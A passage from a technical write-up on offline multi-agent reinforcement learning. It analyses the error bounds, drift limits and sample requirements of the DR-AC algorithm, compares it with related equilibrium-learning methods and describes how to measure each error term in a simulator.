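eₕ(s, a) = min{ H − h + 1, Ψₕ(s, a) + Φₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P⋆ₕ(s′ | s, a) · eₕ₊₁(s′) }.

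Here s and a are the joint state and action, and eₕ₊₁(s′) is the average of the envelope over the policy's actions at s′. The recursion starts from zero after the last step. Ψ bounds the reward error, and Φ bounds the effect of the transition error on the expected next value. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times that state and joint action appear in the data at that step. With high probability, the envelope at the first step bounds the difference between a policy's true and learned values for every product policy, agent and weighting of the objectives.

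The minimum caps the error at the reward still available. If a state and joint action at step 18 of 20 never appear in the data, Ψ + Φ is 21, but only three steps remain, so the error in the envelope is 3. The bounds for DR-AC have no such cap, which is why one of them can reach 1,060.

At a Nash equilibrium of the learned game, no agent gains in that game by deviating. Each agent's true gap is therefore at most the value error under its best deviation plus the value error under the equilibrium. This is the five-term split with the reward and transition errors merged for each policy.

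The recursion contains the true transitions, so the designer cannot calculate it directly. Lin and colleagues replace them with the learned transitions and add Φ once more to cover the difference. They use this to analyze an algorithm that explores the game, but it would also give a computable bound for a fixed dataset. The method doesn't require decoupled transitions, but it uses on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² exploration episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, which can both grow exponentially with the number of agents.

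### When agents cannot observe their full state

The likelihood guarantee assumes that the logs record each agent's local state. If a car records only noisy sensor readings, the next reading may depend on the whole history. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study this problem for agents that have decoupled dynamics and keep collecting new data. They treat each agent's last m observations, and the actions between them, as its state.

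More data reduces the sampling error in the transition estimates but not their bias, which is at most (1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹. Here ρ is the rate at which new observations make older information irrelevant. The reward estimates have a larger bias because errors in the other agents' state distributions affect agent i's average reward. The bound on this bias includes N²H(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹.

With ten agents, 20 steps and ρ = 0.5, that part of the reward bound falls from about 16 at m = 8 to 0.004 at m = 20. But longer histories are much harder to cover. With five actions per agent, the same increase in m multiplies the number of episodes the guarantee requires by at least 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

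Jordan and Kamgarpour also need a coverage assumption. They compare how often an agent's best response and its next trained policy reach each history, and require the weighted average of these ratios over training to be bounded. Like C_S, this condition concerns one agent at a time, but it does not have to hold for every policy. A fixed dataset cannot adapt during training, so from the start its recorded histories would have to cover both the trained policies and the deviations.

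## Bounding the online-learning term

The online-learning term is what an agent could still gain inside the learned game. Longer training can reduce it, but training also moves the policies away from the data, which increases the reward and transition errors. DR-AC's actor update is designed to limit both.

### The actor update

For each context, step and local state, DR-AC chooses agent i's next action probabilities by solving

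πᵗ⁺¹ = argmin over p of [ −Σₐ p(a)·Q̂ᵗ(a) + λ·χ²(p, ν) + (1/η)·D(p, πᵗ) ],

where D(p, q) = Σₐ (p(a) − q(a))² / ν(a). All the quantities belong to agent i at that context, step and state, so the formula omits those labels. In a one-step game, Q̂ᵗ(a) is the average learned reward for action a against the other agents' current policies.

The first part favors actions with high estimated values. The χ² penalty pulls the policy towards the behavior policy ν in every iteration, however long training runs. D, the Bregman divergence of χ², penalizes large changes from one iteration to the next. It is the amount by which χ² at p exceeds its linear approximation around q.

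Both penalties are needed. Without the χ² penalty, many small steps could carry the policy far from the data. Without the Bregman penalty, each agent would respond only to the others' latest policies, and the agents could cycle forever with high regret.

When no action's probability reaches zero, the solution is

πᵗ⁺¹(a) = [ πᵗ(a) + ηλ·ν(a) + (η/2)·ν(a)·(Q̂ᵗ(a) − Q̄ᵗ) ] / (1 + ηλ),

where Q̄ᵗ is the average of Q̂ᵗ under ν. The last part is proportional to ν(a), so an action that is rare in the data gains probability slowly, and an action that never appears in the data gains none.

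At the narrow bridge, each car went 20% of the time in the data, and the learned reward wrongly gives 0.8 when both go. In the first iteration, going is worth 0.96 and waiting 0.1. With η = λ = 0.1, each car's probability of going rises from 0.2 to about 0.207. The table shows the two cars' policies after many iterations for several values of λ.

| λ | Probability of going | χ² from the data | Regret in the learned game | Gap in the true game |
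|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.63 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

As λ decreases, regret in the learned game falls steadily, but the true gap falls and then rises. The very small gap at λ = 0.1 is partly luck, because the true game has an equilibrium in which each car goes two thirds of the time.

Zhan and colleagues note that other penalties would work in practice, including the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of p/ν under p. They chose χ² because it makes the analysis tractable. The choice affects the guarantee because a small KL divergence does not imply a small χ². If cars in the data went one time in a million and a policy goes 5% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.5, but χ² is about 2,500.

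### The regret lemma

Suppose the values Q̂ᵗ(a) lie between 0 and B, and training starts from π¹ = ν. Zhan and colleagues prove that, for every alternative μ at a given state,

Σₜ Σₐ (μ(a) − πᵗ(a))·Q̂ᵗ(a) + λ Σₜ χ²(πᵗ, ν) ≤ (Tλ + 1/η)·χ²(μ, ν) + ηTB²/4.

The first sum on the left is the regret at that state. The second adds the penalties for all policies up to and including πᵀ⁺¹. The proof bounds the regret in each iteration and then adds up these bounds.

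1. Since πᵗ⁺¹ minimizes the objective, moving from it towards μ cannot lower the objective. This bounds η Σₐ (μ − πᵗ⁺¹)·Q̂ᵗ by the sum of two expressions. One comes from the Bregman term and the other from the χ² penalty.
2. The Bregman expression equals D(μ, πᵗ) − D(μ, πᵗ⁺¹) − D(πᵗ⁺¹, πᵗ). This is an identity about squared distances, because D is a squared distance in which each action has weight 1/ν(a).
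3. The penalty expression is at most ηλ·[ χ²(μ, ν) − χ²(πᵗ⁺¹, ν) ], because χ² is convex.
4. The regret concerns πᵗ, but step 1 concerns πᵗ⁺¹. The difference is η Σₐ (πᵗ⁺¹ − πᵗ)·Q̂ᵗ, which is at most D(πᵗ⁺¹, πᵗ) + η²B²/4. This follows from applying xy ≤ x² + y²/4 to each action. The D(πᵗ⁺¹, πᵗ) here cancels the one in step 2.
5. Add the results over t = 1, …, T and divide by η. The differences D(μ, πᵗ) − D(μ, πᵗ⁺¹) telescope, leaving at most D(μ, π¹), which equals χ²(μ, ν) because π¹ = ν.

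Dividing the right side by T gives λ·χ²(μ, ν) + χ²(μ, ν)/(ηT) + ηB²/4. The first term comes from regularizing towards the data and does not shrink with more iterations. The second comes from starting at ν, and the third from responding to each Q̂ᵗ one iteration late.

The bound applies to the total of the two sums on the left, as the bridge example shows. For λ = 0.1, a car's long-run regret is 0.20 and its penalty is 0.1 × 1.22, or about 0.12. The total of 0.32 is below the bound of λ·χ²(μ, ν) = 0.4, where μ is the policy of always going.

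For one-step games, Zhan and colleagues keep the penalty sum, which most regret bounds would discard because it is never negative. They keep it because the reward error under the trained policies grows with agent i's own divergence from the data. They bound that error by a multiple of λχ²(πᵗ, ν) plus terms that do not involve agent i's divergence. The penalty sum cancels that multiple, so only the other agents' drift remains in the bound.

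The bound for games with several steps does not use this cancellation, because the penalty sum is an average over the local states that the deviation reaches, whereas the reward error depends on the states that the trained policy reaches. The multi-step bound therefore also includes the worst-case drift of agent i itself.

### From regret at one state to regret in the game

The lemma bounds regret over actions at one state. Extending it to a whole episode requires the performance difference lemma, which rests on the recursion that Zhan and colleagues prove for the critic's estimate:

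Q̂ᵗₕ(sᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ r̂ᵢ,ₕ(c, s, a) ] + Σₛ′ P̂ᵢ,ₕ(s′ | c, sᵢ, aᵢ)·V̂ᵗₕ₊₁(s′).

The expectation is over the other agents, and V̂ᵗₕ₊₁(s′) is the average of Q̂ᵗₕ₊₁(s′, ·) under agent i's own policy. This recursion is a Bellman equation, which defines the value at each step as that step's reward plus the expected value at the next step.

To prove it, we split the expected total into the reward at step h and everything after it. The first part is the expectation in the formula. For the second, we move every agent forward one step. Agent i's next state comes from its own learned model P̂ᵢ. The other agents' states at step h came from their learned distribution, so their next states follow their learned distribution for step h + 1, which is the distribution V̂ᵗₕ₊₁ averages over.

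The proof relies here on decoupled transitions, meaning that agent i's action does not affect where the other agents go next. If a braking car holds up the car behind it, the second car's next position depends on the first car's action, so no single distribution over the second car's positions gives the right average for every action of the first. The other agents' policies must also depend only on their own states and the public context, since otherwise they could react to agent i's position.

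The performance difference lemma follows from the recursion. When agent i follows the deviation μᵢ, the average of Q̂ᵗₕ under μᵢ minus V̂ᵗₕ at each step equals the expected reward, plus the expected V̂ᵗₕ₊₁, minus V̂ᵗₕ. Adding these differences over the episode cancels every intermediate V̂ᵗ and leaves the expected total reward under μᵢ minus V̂ᵗ₁, which is agent i's gain from deviating in the learned game.

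Because decoupling keeps the probability that μᵢ reaches each local state the same in every iteration, the regret lemma applies at each state separately.

No estimated value exceeds H, so B = H. For a deviation whose average χ² divergence from the data is at most C at every step, the average of the online-learning term over training is at most

HλC + HC/(ηT) + ηH³/4,

plus the extra mismatch of order H³·√(C_S·C·ε_P) from the transition analysis. The last term has some slack, because at step h only H − h + 1 rewards remain. Using this smaller range at each step replaces H³ with the sum of the squares from 1 to H. For a 20-step episode, this reduces 8,000 to 2,870.

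The regret lemma assumes nothing about Q̂ᵗ except its range. The same regret bound therefore holds for agent i whether the other agents follow DR-AC, use a different rule, or choose their policies to make agent i do badly.

### Estimating the critic

These bounds use the exact expected values in the learned game. In a large game, the designer estimates these values by simulation and regression. Zhan and colleagues draw agent i's action from its behavior policy half the time and from its current policy the other half, so that the regression covers both the current policy and any deviation that stays close to the data.

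If the class F of candidate value functions contains the exact one, the error this adds to regret at each step is, up to a constant, at most

√( C·C_S·H²·log(NTH|F|/δ) / M_sim ),

where M_sim is the number of simulated episodes in each regression. With H = 20, C = 4, C_S = 2 and a logarithm of 27, an error of 0.1 at each step requires about 8.6 million simulated episodes (setting the constant to 1). Reducing the total over all 20 steps to 0.1 requires 400 times as many. Each agent, step and iteration also needs its own regression. The simulations run in the learned game, so they cost computing time but require no new data.

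### How far the policies drift from the data

The bounds on the reward and transition errors need a limit on χ²(πᵗ, ν) for every agent. Zhan and colleagues obtain one by comparing the objective at the new policy with its value at the old one. The minimizer πᵗ⁺¹ does at least as well as πᵗ, and its expected value can exceed that of πᵗ by at most B, so

χ²(πᵗ⁺¹, ν) ≤ χ²(πᵗ, ν) + B/λ.

Since χ²(π¹, ν) = 0, this gives χ²(πᵗ, ν) ≤ (t − 1)B/λ. The bound is (t − 1)/λ for one-step rewards between 0 and 1, and at most TH/λ for a Markov game.

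This bound allows the policy to move further away from the data in every iteration because it does not account for the pull towards the data eventually balancing the pull of the estimated values. A more careful calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the drift stops growing.

Define the norm ‖v‖ by ‖v‖² = Σₐ v(a)²/ν(a), so that χ²(p, ν) = ‖p − ν‖². Completing the square in the actor update shows that πᵗ⁺¹ is the closest probability distribution, in this norm, to the point

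z = [ πᵗ + ηλν + (η/2)·νQ̂ᵗ ] / (1 + ηλ),

where νQ̂ᵗ has entries ν(a)·Q̂ᵗ(a). Projecting onto a convex set cannot increase the distance to a point already in the set, and ν is a probability distribution. Therefore ‖πᵗ⁺¹ − ν‖ ≤ ‖z − ν‖. Subtracting ν from z leaves

z − ν = [ (πᵗ − ν) + (η/2)·νQ̂ᵗ ] / (1 + ηλ).

The norm of νQ̂ᵗ is the square root of Σₐ ν(a)·Q̂ᵗ(a)², which is at most B. Writing xₜ for ‖πᵗ − ν‖, the triangle inequality gives

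xₜ₊₁ ≤ (xₜ + ηB/2) / (1 + ηλ).

If xₜ is at most B/(2λ), the right side is at most B/(2λ) too. Since x₁ = 0, it follows that χ²(πᵗ, ν) ≤ B²/(4λ²) in every iteration.

When λ is small, the optimality condition gives a still better bound. Let yₜ = χ²(πᵗ, ν). Moving from πᵗ⁺¹ towards ν cannot lower the objective, so

2(1 + ηλ)·yₜ₊₁ ≤ η Σₐ (πᵗ⁺¹ − ν)·Q̂ᵗ + 2 Σₐ (πᵗ − ν)(πᵗ⁺¹ − ν)/ν.

The first sum is at most B. The last term, including its factor of 2, is at most yₜ + yₜ₊₁, because 2uv ≤ u² + v². Rearranging gives yₜ₊₁ ≤ (yₜ + ηB)/(1 + 2ηλ), and the same induction shows that χ²(πᵗ, ν) ≤ B/(2λ) in every iteration.

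The table compares the bounds at the last iteration for B = 1 and T = 1/λ², the paper's choice of T for one-step games.

| λ | T | (T − 1)/λ | 1/(4λ²) | 1/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 990 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 999,900 | 2,500 | 50 |

The bound B/(2λ) is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose a car went 2% of the time in the data, going is always worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and λ = 0.01. The car's probability of going approaches 1, and its divergence approaches 49, just below the bound of 50.

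Adding the same number to every action's value does not change the actor update, so B can be replaced by the largest difference between the values of two actions at the same state. In a 20-step episode, for example, B can be 2 instead of 20 if a car's choice at any one step changes its expected total reward by at most 2.

For a Markov game, the new bound on the drift is H/(2λ) instead of TH/λ. The transition bounds contain the square root of the drift, so with T = 100 their drift terms become about 14 times smaller. When the interaction rank is above 2, the reward bounds contain higher powers of the drift, so the improvement also changes how much data the guarantee requires.

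### Why coupled transitions make regret hard to control

When agents can affect each other's states, the probability that a deviation reaches a state depends on what the other agents do in iteration t. Regret in the game is then a weighted sum of the regrets at each state, with weights that change during training, so low ordinary regret at every state no longer guarantees low regret in the game.

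Suppose a deviation takes car 1 into a side lane whose entrance car 2 can block. Once car 1 is in the lane, the deviation gains 1 in odd iterations and loses 1 in even ones, so the ordinary regret at that state averages zero. But if car 2 lets car 1 in 90% of the time in odd iterations and 10% in even ones, the deviation gains (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 per iteration on average.

In the proof of the regret lemma, the differences D(μ, πᵗ) − D(μ, πᵗ⁺¹) no longer cancel when each iteration has a weight wₜ. They leave an extra term of up to W·D_max/η, where W is the total change in the weights over training and D_max is the largest value of D(μ, πᵗ). A typical step size η is of order 1/√T, so the bound on average regret vanishes only if W grows more slowly than √T. But each iteration can move a policy by an amount of order η, and over T iterations these movements can add up to order √T, so the simple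 argument fails.

One solution is to use a learning rule whose policies change less in total. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, presenting what was, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to guarantee sublinear regret in general-sum Markov games when every agent runs it. If all agents use the same rule, each can count on the others to change their policies slowly, whereas an adversarial opponent may change its policy quickly.

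The result is limited to tabular games. As Zhan and colleagues note, it also assumes either that agents receive full information about their values or that play reaches every state with some minimum probability. It does not contradict the hardness result of Foster and colleagues, because it covers only deviations that depend on the current state.

### What the hardness results assume

Foster and colleagues' result about computing time assumes that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve every problem in the class PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but the general proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in PPAD, so the usual argument that Nash equilibria can't be computed efficiently rests on a closely related assumption. Foster and colleagues also show that, in an unknown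 game, the number of episodes must grow exponentially with the number of agents. This result is about samples rather than computing time and needs no complexity assumption.

Erez and colleagues note that minimizing regret against adversarial opponents in Markov games is also hard, in both computing time and the amount of data required. The standard computational argument assumes that learning parity functions from noisy examples is hard. (A parity function indicates whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1.) When transitions are decoupled, opponents don't affect agent i's state probabilities, so DR-AC's regret bound can hold even against adversarial opponents.

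### Faster convergence to a CCE

None of these results rules out computing a CCE quickly by other means. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, allow coupled transitions and obtain a CCE gap of order (log A)²·log T / T, where A is the largest number of actions any agent has. The previous best rate was of order (log T)⁵/T. At a million iterations, replacing (log T)⁵ with log T reduces the bound by a factor of about 36,000, before accounting for differences in the constants.

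The algorithm treats each state and step as a separate one-step game whose payoffs include estimated future values. The agents update their policies with an optimistic rule, which uses the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. The algorithm updates the estimates of future values gradually. The step size adapts during training and shrinks when an agent's recent regrets are all very negative, so that past success doesn't dominate the agent's next policy.

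At every step, the agents share a new random draw that selects the iteration whose policy they all follow for that step. The algorithm avoids Foster and colleagues' hardness result because it therefore does not return a uniform mixture of T product policies. The agents need shared randomness throughout the episode, whereas DR-AC needs only one shared draw at the start.

For one-step games, Soleymani and Piliouras proved a constant bound on total regret in 2026, which removes the factor of log T and gives a rate of order 1/T. That bound does not carry over directly to Markov games, because the analysis of Yorulmaz and Basar requires low regret under unequal weights on the iterations.

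Both fast rules require exact expected payoffs. This is a strong assumption in an unknown environment, but in a learned game the designer can calculate these payoffs from r̂ and P̂, at least when the game is small enough. The designer could therefore use a faster rule to reduce the online-learning term. However, neither rule penalizes distance from the behavior policy, so the drift bounds above would no longer hold.

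## Choosing the parameters and working out how much data is needed

A small λ lets the agents exploit the learned game fully but also lets their policies move away from the data. More iterations reduce regret but, in Zhan and colleagues' analysis, raise the bound on how far the policies may have moved. To balance both trade-offs, they add up the bounds and choose λ, η and T so that the largest ones are equal.

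### The exponent for one-step games

Suppose the rewards have interaction rank K and the deviation's χ² divergence from the behavior policy is at most C. For a contextual game, the bounds then add up, apart from constant factors, to

Cλ + C/(ηT) + η/4 + √( C·ε_data·(2N²T/λ)ᴷ⁻¹ ) + (ε_data/λ)·(2N²T/λ)ᴷ⁻¹.

The first three parts bound the online-learning term. The square root bounds the reward error under the deviation, and the last part bounds the reward error under the trained policies. The ratio T/λ is the paper's limit on each policy's divergence from the data.

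Setting η = λ and T = 1/λ² turns the first three parts into Cλ, Cλ and λ/4, and turns T/λ into 1/λ³. Write G for (2N²)ᴷ⁻¹·ε_data. The last part is then G/λ³ᴷ⁻², which equals λ when λ³ᴷ⁻¹ = G. With that choice the square root equals √C·λ, so no part exceeds the order of Cλ, and

Gapᵢ(π̂) ≤ order of C·G^(1/(3K−1)), plus the off-support loss.

Since ε_data is proportional to 1/M, the first part of this bound falls as M^(−1/(3K−1)). For K = 2 the exponent is −1/5, so halving this part requires 32 times as much data. With ten agents and K = 2, λ = 0.1 corresponds to η = 0.1 and T = 100. The error on the data must then be 0.1⁵/200, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, which requires about 440 million samples if the logarithm in ε_data is 22.

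### Why the Markov-game exponent is worse

For a Markov game, let ε_M = log(NH|R||𝒫|/δ)/M cover both the reward and the transition fits. Leaving out the transition terms for now, the sum is

HCλ + HC/(ηT) + ηH³/4 + H·√( C·(C_S·TH/λ)ᴷ·(2N²)ᴷ⁻¹·ε_M ).

Zhan and colleagues set η = λ/H² and T = H²/λ², which makes each of the first three parts of order HCλ or smaller. The drift limit TH/λ becomes H³/λ³. Apart from the factor √C, the square root then matches Hλ when

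λ³ᴷ⁺² = C_Sᴷ · H³ᴷ · (2N²)ᴷ⁻¹ · ε_M.

The gap is of order C·H·λ plus the off-support loss, so the first term falls as M^(−1/(3K+2)). For K = 2 the exponent is −1/8, so halving that term takes 256 times as much data.

The exponent changes because the drift limit is raised to the power K in the Markov-game bound but K − 1 in the one-step bound, not because of the extra steps or the transition model. The additional factor is agent i's own drift, which raises the reward error under the trained policies.

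In a one-step game, the penalty left over from the regret lemma pays for that drift. Let x be agent i's own average divergence from the data. Each part of the reward error is at most of the form √(x·y), plus a smaller term without x, where y contains ε_data and the other agents' drift. For n parts, the inequality

√(x·y) ≤ λx/n + n·y/(4λ)

splits the product. Adding over all n parts gives λx plus terms that do not depend on x. The regret lemma supplies exactly −λx, so the two cancel.

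This cancellation fails in a Markov game, so the worst-case drift of agent i stays in the bound. The drift also stays in the bound if we skip the cancellation in a one-step game. The condition then becomes G/λ³ᴷ = λ², which gives the exponent 1/(3K+2) in both games.

### More iterations and the drift bound

The following table varies only T in the ten-agent, one-step example, with λ = η = 0.1, ε_data = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and C = 2. The last column replaces the paper's drift limit T/λ with 1/(2λ), a limit that comes from the analysis of the actor update and does not grow with T.

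| T | Online-learning term | Reward errors, drift limit T/λ | Total | Total with drift limit 1/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.05 | 2.28 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.69 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 0.24 |

No agent can gain more than 1 in this game, so the paper's bound becomes uninformative at 1,000 iterations. The policies need not have moved any further from the data by then, so a designer who stopped at T = 100 because of the formula would be reacting to a loose bound.

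A drift limit that does not depend on T also improves the exponents. Only the first row of the next table comes from the paper. The other rows come from repeating the same balancing with the two tighter limits, and they apply to Markov games with K ≥ 2.

| Drift limit (one-step / Markov) | One-step exponent | Markov exponent | Markov exponent for K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/λ / TH/λ | 1/(3K−1) | 1/(3K+2) | 1/8 |
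| 1/(4λ²) / H²/(4λ²) | 1/(2K) | 1/(2K+2) | 1/6 |
| 1/(2λ) / H/(2λ) | 1/(K+1) | 1/(K+2) | 1/4 |

For the last row, the one-step condition is G/λᴷ = λ, and the Markov condition is λᴷ⁺² = C_Sᴷ·Hᴷ·(2N²)ᴷ⁻¹·ε_M. The algorithm is the same in all three rows. With the tighter limits, T only needs to be at least H²/λ², and a larger T does not worsen the bound.

### A worked sample requirement

Let C_A be the largest concentrability coefficient for any single agent's actions, over all policies. If C_A is finite, every deviation belongs to the covered class with C = C_A, and the off-support loss is zero. For a target gap g, Zhan and colleagues then require

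M ≥ order of C_A³ᴷ⁺² · C_Sᴷ · H⁶ᴷ⁺² · (2N²)ᴷ⁻¹ · L / g³ᴷ⁺²,

where L is the logarithm in ε_M. Take K = 2, ten agents, five steps, both coefficients equal to 2 and a target gap of 1, when the largest possible return is 5. The requirement is

2⁸ × 2² × 5¹⁴ × 200 × L = 1.25 × 10¹⁵ × L.

With a million candidate rewards, a million candidate transition models and δ = 0.05, L is about 35. Each step then requires about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ samples, which would take nearly 1,400 years to collect at a million samples a second.

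Most of this number comes from the drift limit. The target corresponds to λ = 0.1 and T = 2,500, so TH/λ is 125,000. But C_A = 2, so 1 + χ² cannot exceed 2 for any policy, however long training runs. The proof therefore allows for drift that the coverage assumption rules out.

No penalty is needed if the coverage assumption is used directly. With λ = 0, the reward errors are of order H·√((C_S·C_A)ᴷ·(2N²)ᴷ⁻¹·ε_M) and the transition errors are of order H²N·√(C_S·C_A·ε_M). More iterations can make the online-learning term as small as desired. In this example, the regret lemma bounds that term by 0.1 after 62,500 iterations with a suitable η. The gap then falls as 1/√M.

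| Argument | Drift factor used | Samples per step, divided by L | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published theorem | TH/λ = 125,000 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 256 times |
| Drift limit H²/(4λ²) | H²/λ² = 2,500 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 64 times |
| Drift limit H/(2λ) | H/λ = 50 | 2 × 10⁸ | 16 times |
| Coverage used directly, λ = 0 | C_A = 2 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 4 times |

All four rows ignore constant factors, and only the first is in the paper. The penalty is still useful when C_A is very large or infinite, because the last row then gives no useful bound. The regularized bounds still hold for a smaller covered class, but they include an off-support loss.

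### What the sample bound is good for

For fixed K, the amount of data the theorem requires grows with the number of agents N as N²⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾, ignoring the logarithm, so doubling the number of agents in a pairwise game quadruples it. This factor appears in the reward part of all four arguments in the table, which suggests that it does not depend on how the proof handles drift.

The other exponents are less trustworthy. When K = 2, doubling the episode length multiplies the published data requirement by 16,384, but multiplies the version with the drift limit H/(2λ) by only 64. The dependence on coverage is also steeper than in the paper's summary table, which lists Cᴷ for a single-agent coverage coefficient C, whereas the theorem contains C_A³ᴷ⁺²·C_Sᴷ. If both coefficients equal C and K = 2, this factor is C¹⁰, which improves on the Cᴺ of an unrestricted game only when there are more than ten agents.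 However, using coverage directly gives (C_S·C_A)ᴷ in the reward part.

The bound is unsuitable for planning a dataset. Zhan and colleagues, in their 50-agent experiment, set M so that σN/M = 0.1, where the reward noise ranges from −σ to σ. M is therefore 500σ, so even noise between −10 and 10, which is wider than the range of the rewards, would require only 5,000 samples. The pairwise critic still came close to an equilibrium. That game has one step and an easy reward, so its sample size doesn't carry over to other games, but it shows that a particular game can need far fewer samples than the worst-case bound requires.

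The formula for λ is no better as a tuning rule. With a million samples per step in the worked example, it gives λ of about 2.1 and T of about 5, so the agents would stop after about five iterations, close to where they started. The bound on the gap would be about 21, although no agent can earn more than 5 in this game. A designer will do better by trying several values of λ in a simulator and measuring the gap.

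### Which term dominates

With the paper's parameters, the online-learning term and the reward error under the trained policies are of similar order by design. The transition terms come along for free or spoil the bound, depending on K. Relative to Hλ, their largest part is

H·N·( λ³ / (2·C_S·N²·H³) )^((K−1)/2).

For K = 2 this ratio is √(λ³/(2·C_S·H)). The bound on the gap is below the largest possible return only if λ < 1/C. Since C is at least 1, the ratio is then less than 0.71. In the worked example it is 0.007. Learning the reward's pairwise parts to the required accuracy takes so much data that the transition model is almost exact by then. For K = 1 the ratio is N·H, which is 50 in the example.

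| Situation | Largest part of the bound |
|---|---|
| Paper's parameters, K ≥ 2 | Online-learning term, followed by the reward error under the trained policies |
| Paper's parameters, K = 1 | Transition errors |
| T far below H²/λ² | Online-learning term, through HC/(ηT) |
| T far above H²/λ², drift limit TH/λ, K ≥ 2 | Reward error under the trained policies, which grows as T^(K/2) |
| Finite coverage coefficients, λ = 0, K = 2 | Transition errors if H² > 2·C_S·C_A, otherwise reward errors |
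| The best deviation needs an action missing from the data | Off-support loss, which can be as large as H |

The table ranks upper bounds. In a particular game, the actual errors may come in a different order.

### A mismatch when K = 1

When K = 1, the published theorem requires C_A⁵·C_S·H⁸·L/g⁵ samples, or 2.5 × 10⁷ × L in the worked example, and N appears only inside the logarithm. But the proof in the appendix has a transition term, H²N·√(C_S·TH·ε_M/λ). With the chosen parameters, this term is N·H times as large as Hλ, so the stated bound does not follow from the proof. The October 2024 preprint and the conference version have the same term and parameters.

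The simplest repair is to collect enough data to bring the transition term down to Hλ, which multiplies the data requirement by N²H², or 2,500 here. A sharper argument avoids most of this increase. The factor N comes from summing all the agents' transition errors, but a rank-1 reward does not depend on where the other agents are. Only agent i's own transition model matters, so N drops out and a factor of H² remains. The tighter drift limit then more than offsets this factor.

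| Argument for K = 1 | Samples per step, divided by L |
|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| Appendix proof, with enough data for its transition term | 6.25 × 10¹⁰ |
| Agent i's own transition error only | 6.25 × 10⁸ |
| The same, with drift limit H/(2λ) | 2.5 × 10⁵ |

The theorem's conclusion can therefore be proved with a different argument, at least up to constants and for targets like this one. The flaw matters little in practice, since a rank-1 game with decoupled transitions separates into N single-agent problems.

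### Faster rates under other assumptions

Other offline methods have better exponents, usually because they assume more about coverage or change the target. Zhan and colleagues note that an earlier method by Cui and Du for general-sum games needs only on the order of 1/g² samples. That method requires unilateral coverage, whose coefficient can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and it evaluates every candidate joint policy.

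Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage*, study two-player zero-sum contextual games in which players also have private information, such as their own valuations in an auction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on exploitability (how much players can gain by deviating) falls as 1/√M + 1/√T, where M is the amount of data and T is the number of iterations. More data and more iterations both tighten the bound, which has no term that grows with T.

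Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, obtain a rate of 1/√M + 1/T for a CCE in one-step games with any number of players. They also prove a rate of 1/M for a Nash equilibrium, but each player's objective there includes a KL penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy. With a penalty of weight λ, the Nash bound is of order

N · C_uni · e^(N/λ) · log(|Q|/δ) / (λM),

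where |Q| is the number of candidate reward functions. C_uni compares the data with play in which one agent deviates and all the others follow the reference policy. If the reference is the behavior policy, C_uni is no larger than the single-agent coefficient C_A. The exponential dependence on the number of agents reappears in e^(N/λ), which accounts for the learned policies moving away from the reference. For ten agents this factor is about 22,000 at λ = 1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at λ = 0.1.

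Increasing λ to control the exponential weakens the result in another way, because an agent's true gain from a deviation can exceed its gain in the penalized game by up to λ times the deviation's KL divergence from the reference. The 1/M rate therefore applies to the penalized gap at a fixed λ, not to the gap in the original game.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the 1/M rate to several steps under unilateral coverage. The result requires a penalty weight of at least 4H², where H is the number of steps. With five steps, the weight must be at least 100 while total rewards cannot exceed 5, so the penalty outweighs the reward unless the policy changes very little.

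### Measuring each term in a simulator

A designer can use a simulator with known rewards and dynamics to find which error is causing problems in a particular system, because every value in the five-term split can then be measured. This can't be determined from any of these bounds.

1. Generate a dataset in the simulator with a behavior policy that resembles the real one. Fit the models, train the agents and save the policies from every iteration.
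2. For each agent, find the best deviation in the true game against the saved mixture. With decoupled transitions, this is a single-agent planning problem. Its reward for each local state and action is the true reward averaged over the other agents and over all the iterations.
3. Estimate the six values in the chain that leads from the deviation's true value to the trained policies' true value. For the two values that combine learned rewards with true dynamics, run episodes in the simulator and score them with the learned reward. Scoring the same episodes with the true reward removes much of the noise from the difference.
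4. Subtract each value from the one before it to get the five terms, and compare their sum with a separate estimate of the gap. A disagreement beyond sampling error points to a bug.
5. Measure both models' errors on fresh samples from the data distribution. Then repeat the experiment with four times as much data and, separately, with four times as many iterations.

With five steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of an episode's return is at most 2.5. Estimating one value with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes at most 62,500 episodes.

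| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A model's error is large on fresh samples from the data distribution and falls as M grows | Too few samples | More data from the same source |
| A model's error is small on those samples but large under the deviation or the trained policies | Distribution shift | Data from policies that take the missing actions or reach the missing states |
| The reward error on fresh samples levels off above zero as M grows | The reward class cannot represent the true reward | A higher interaction rank or a different reward class |
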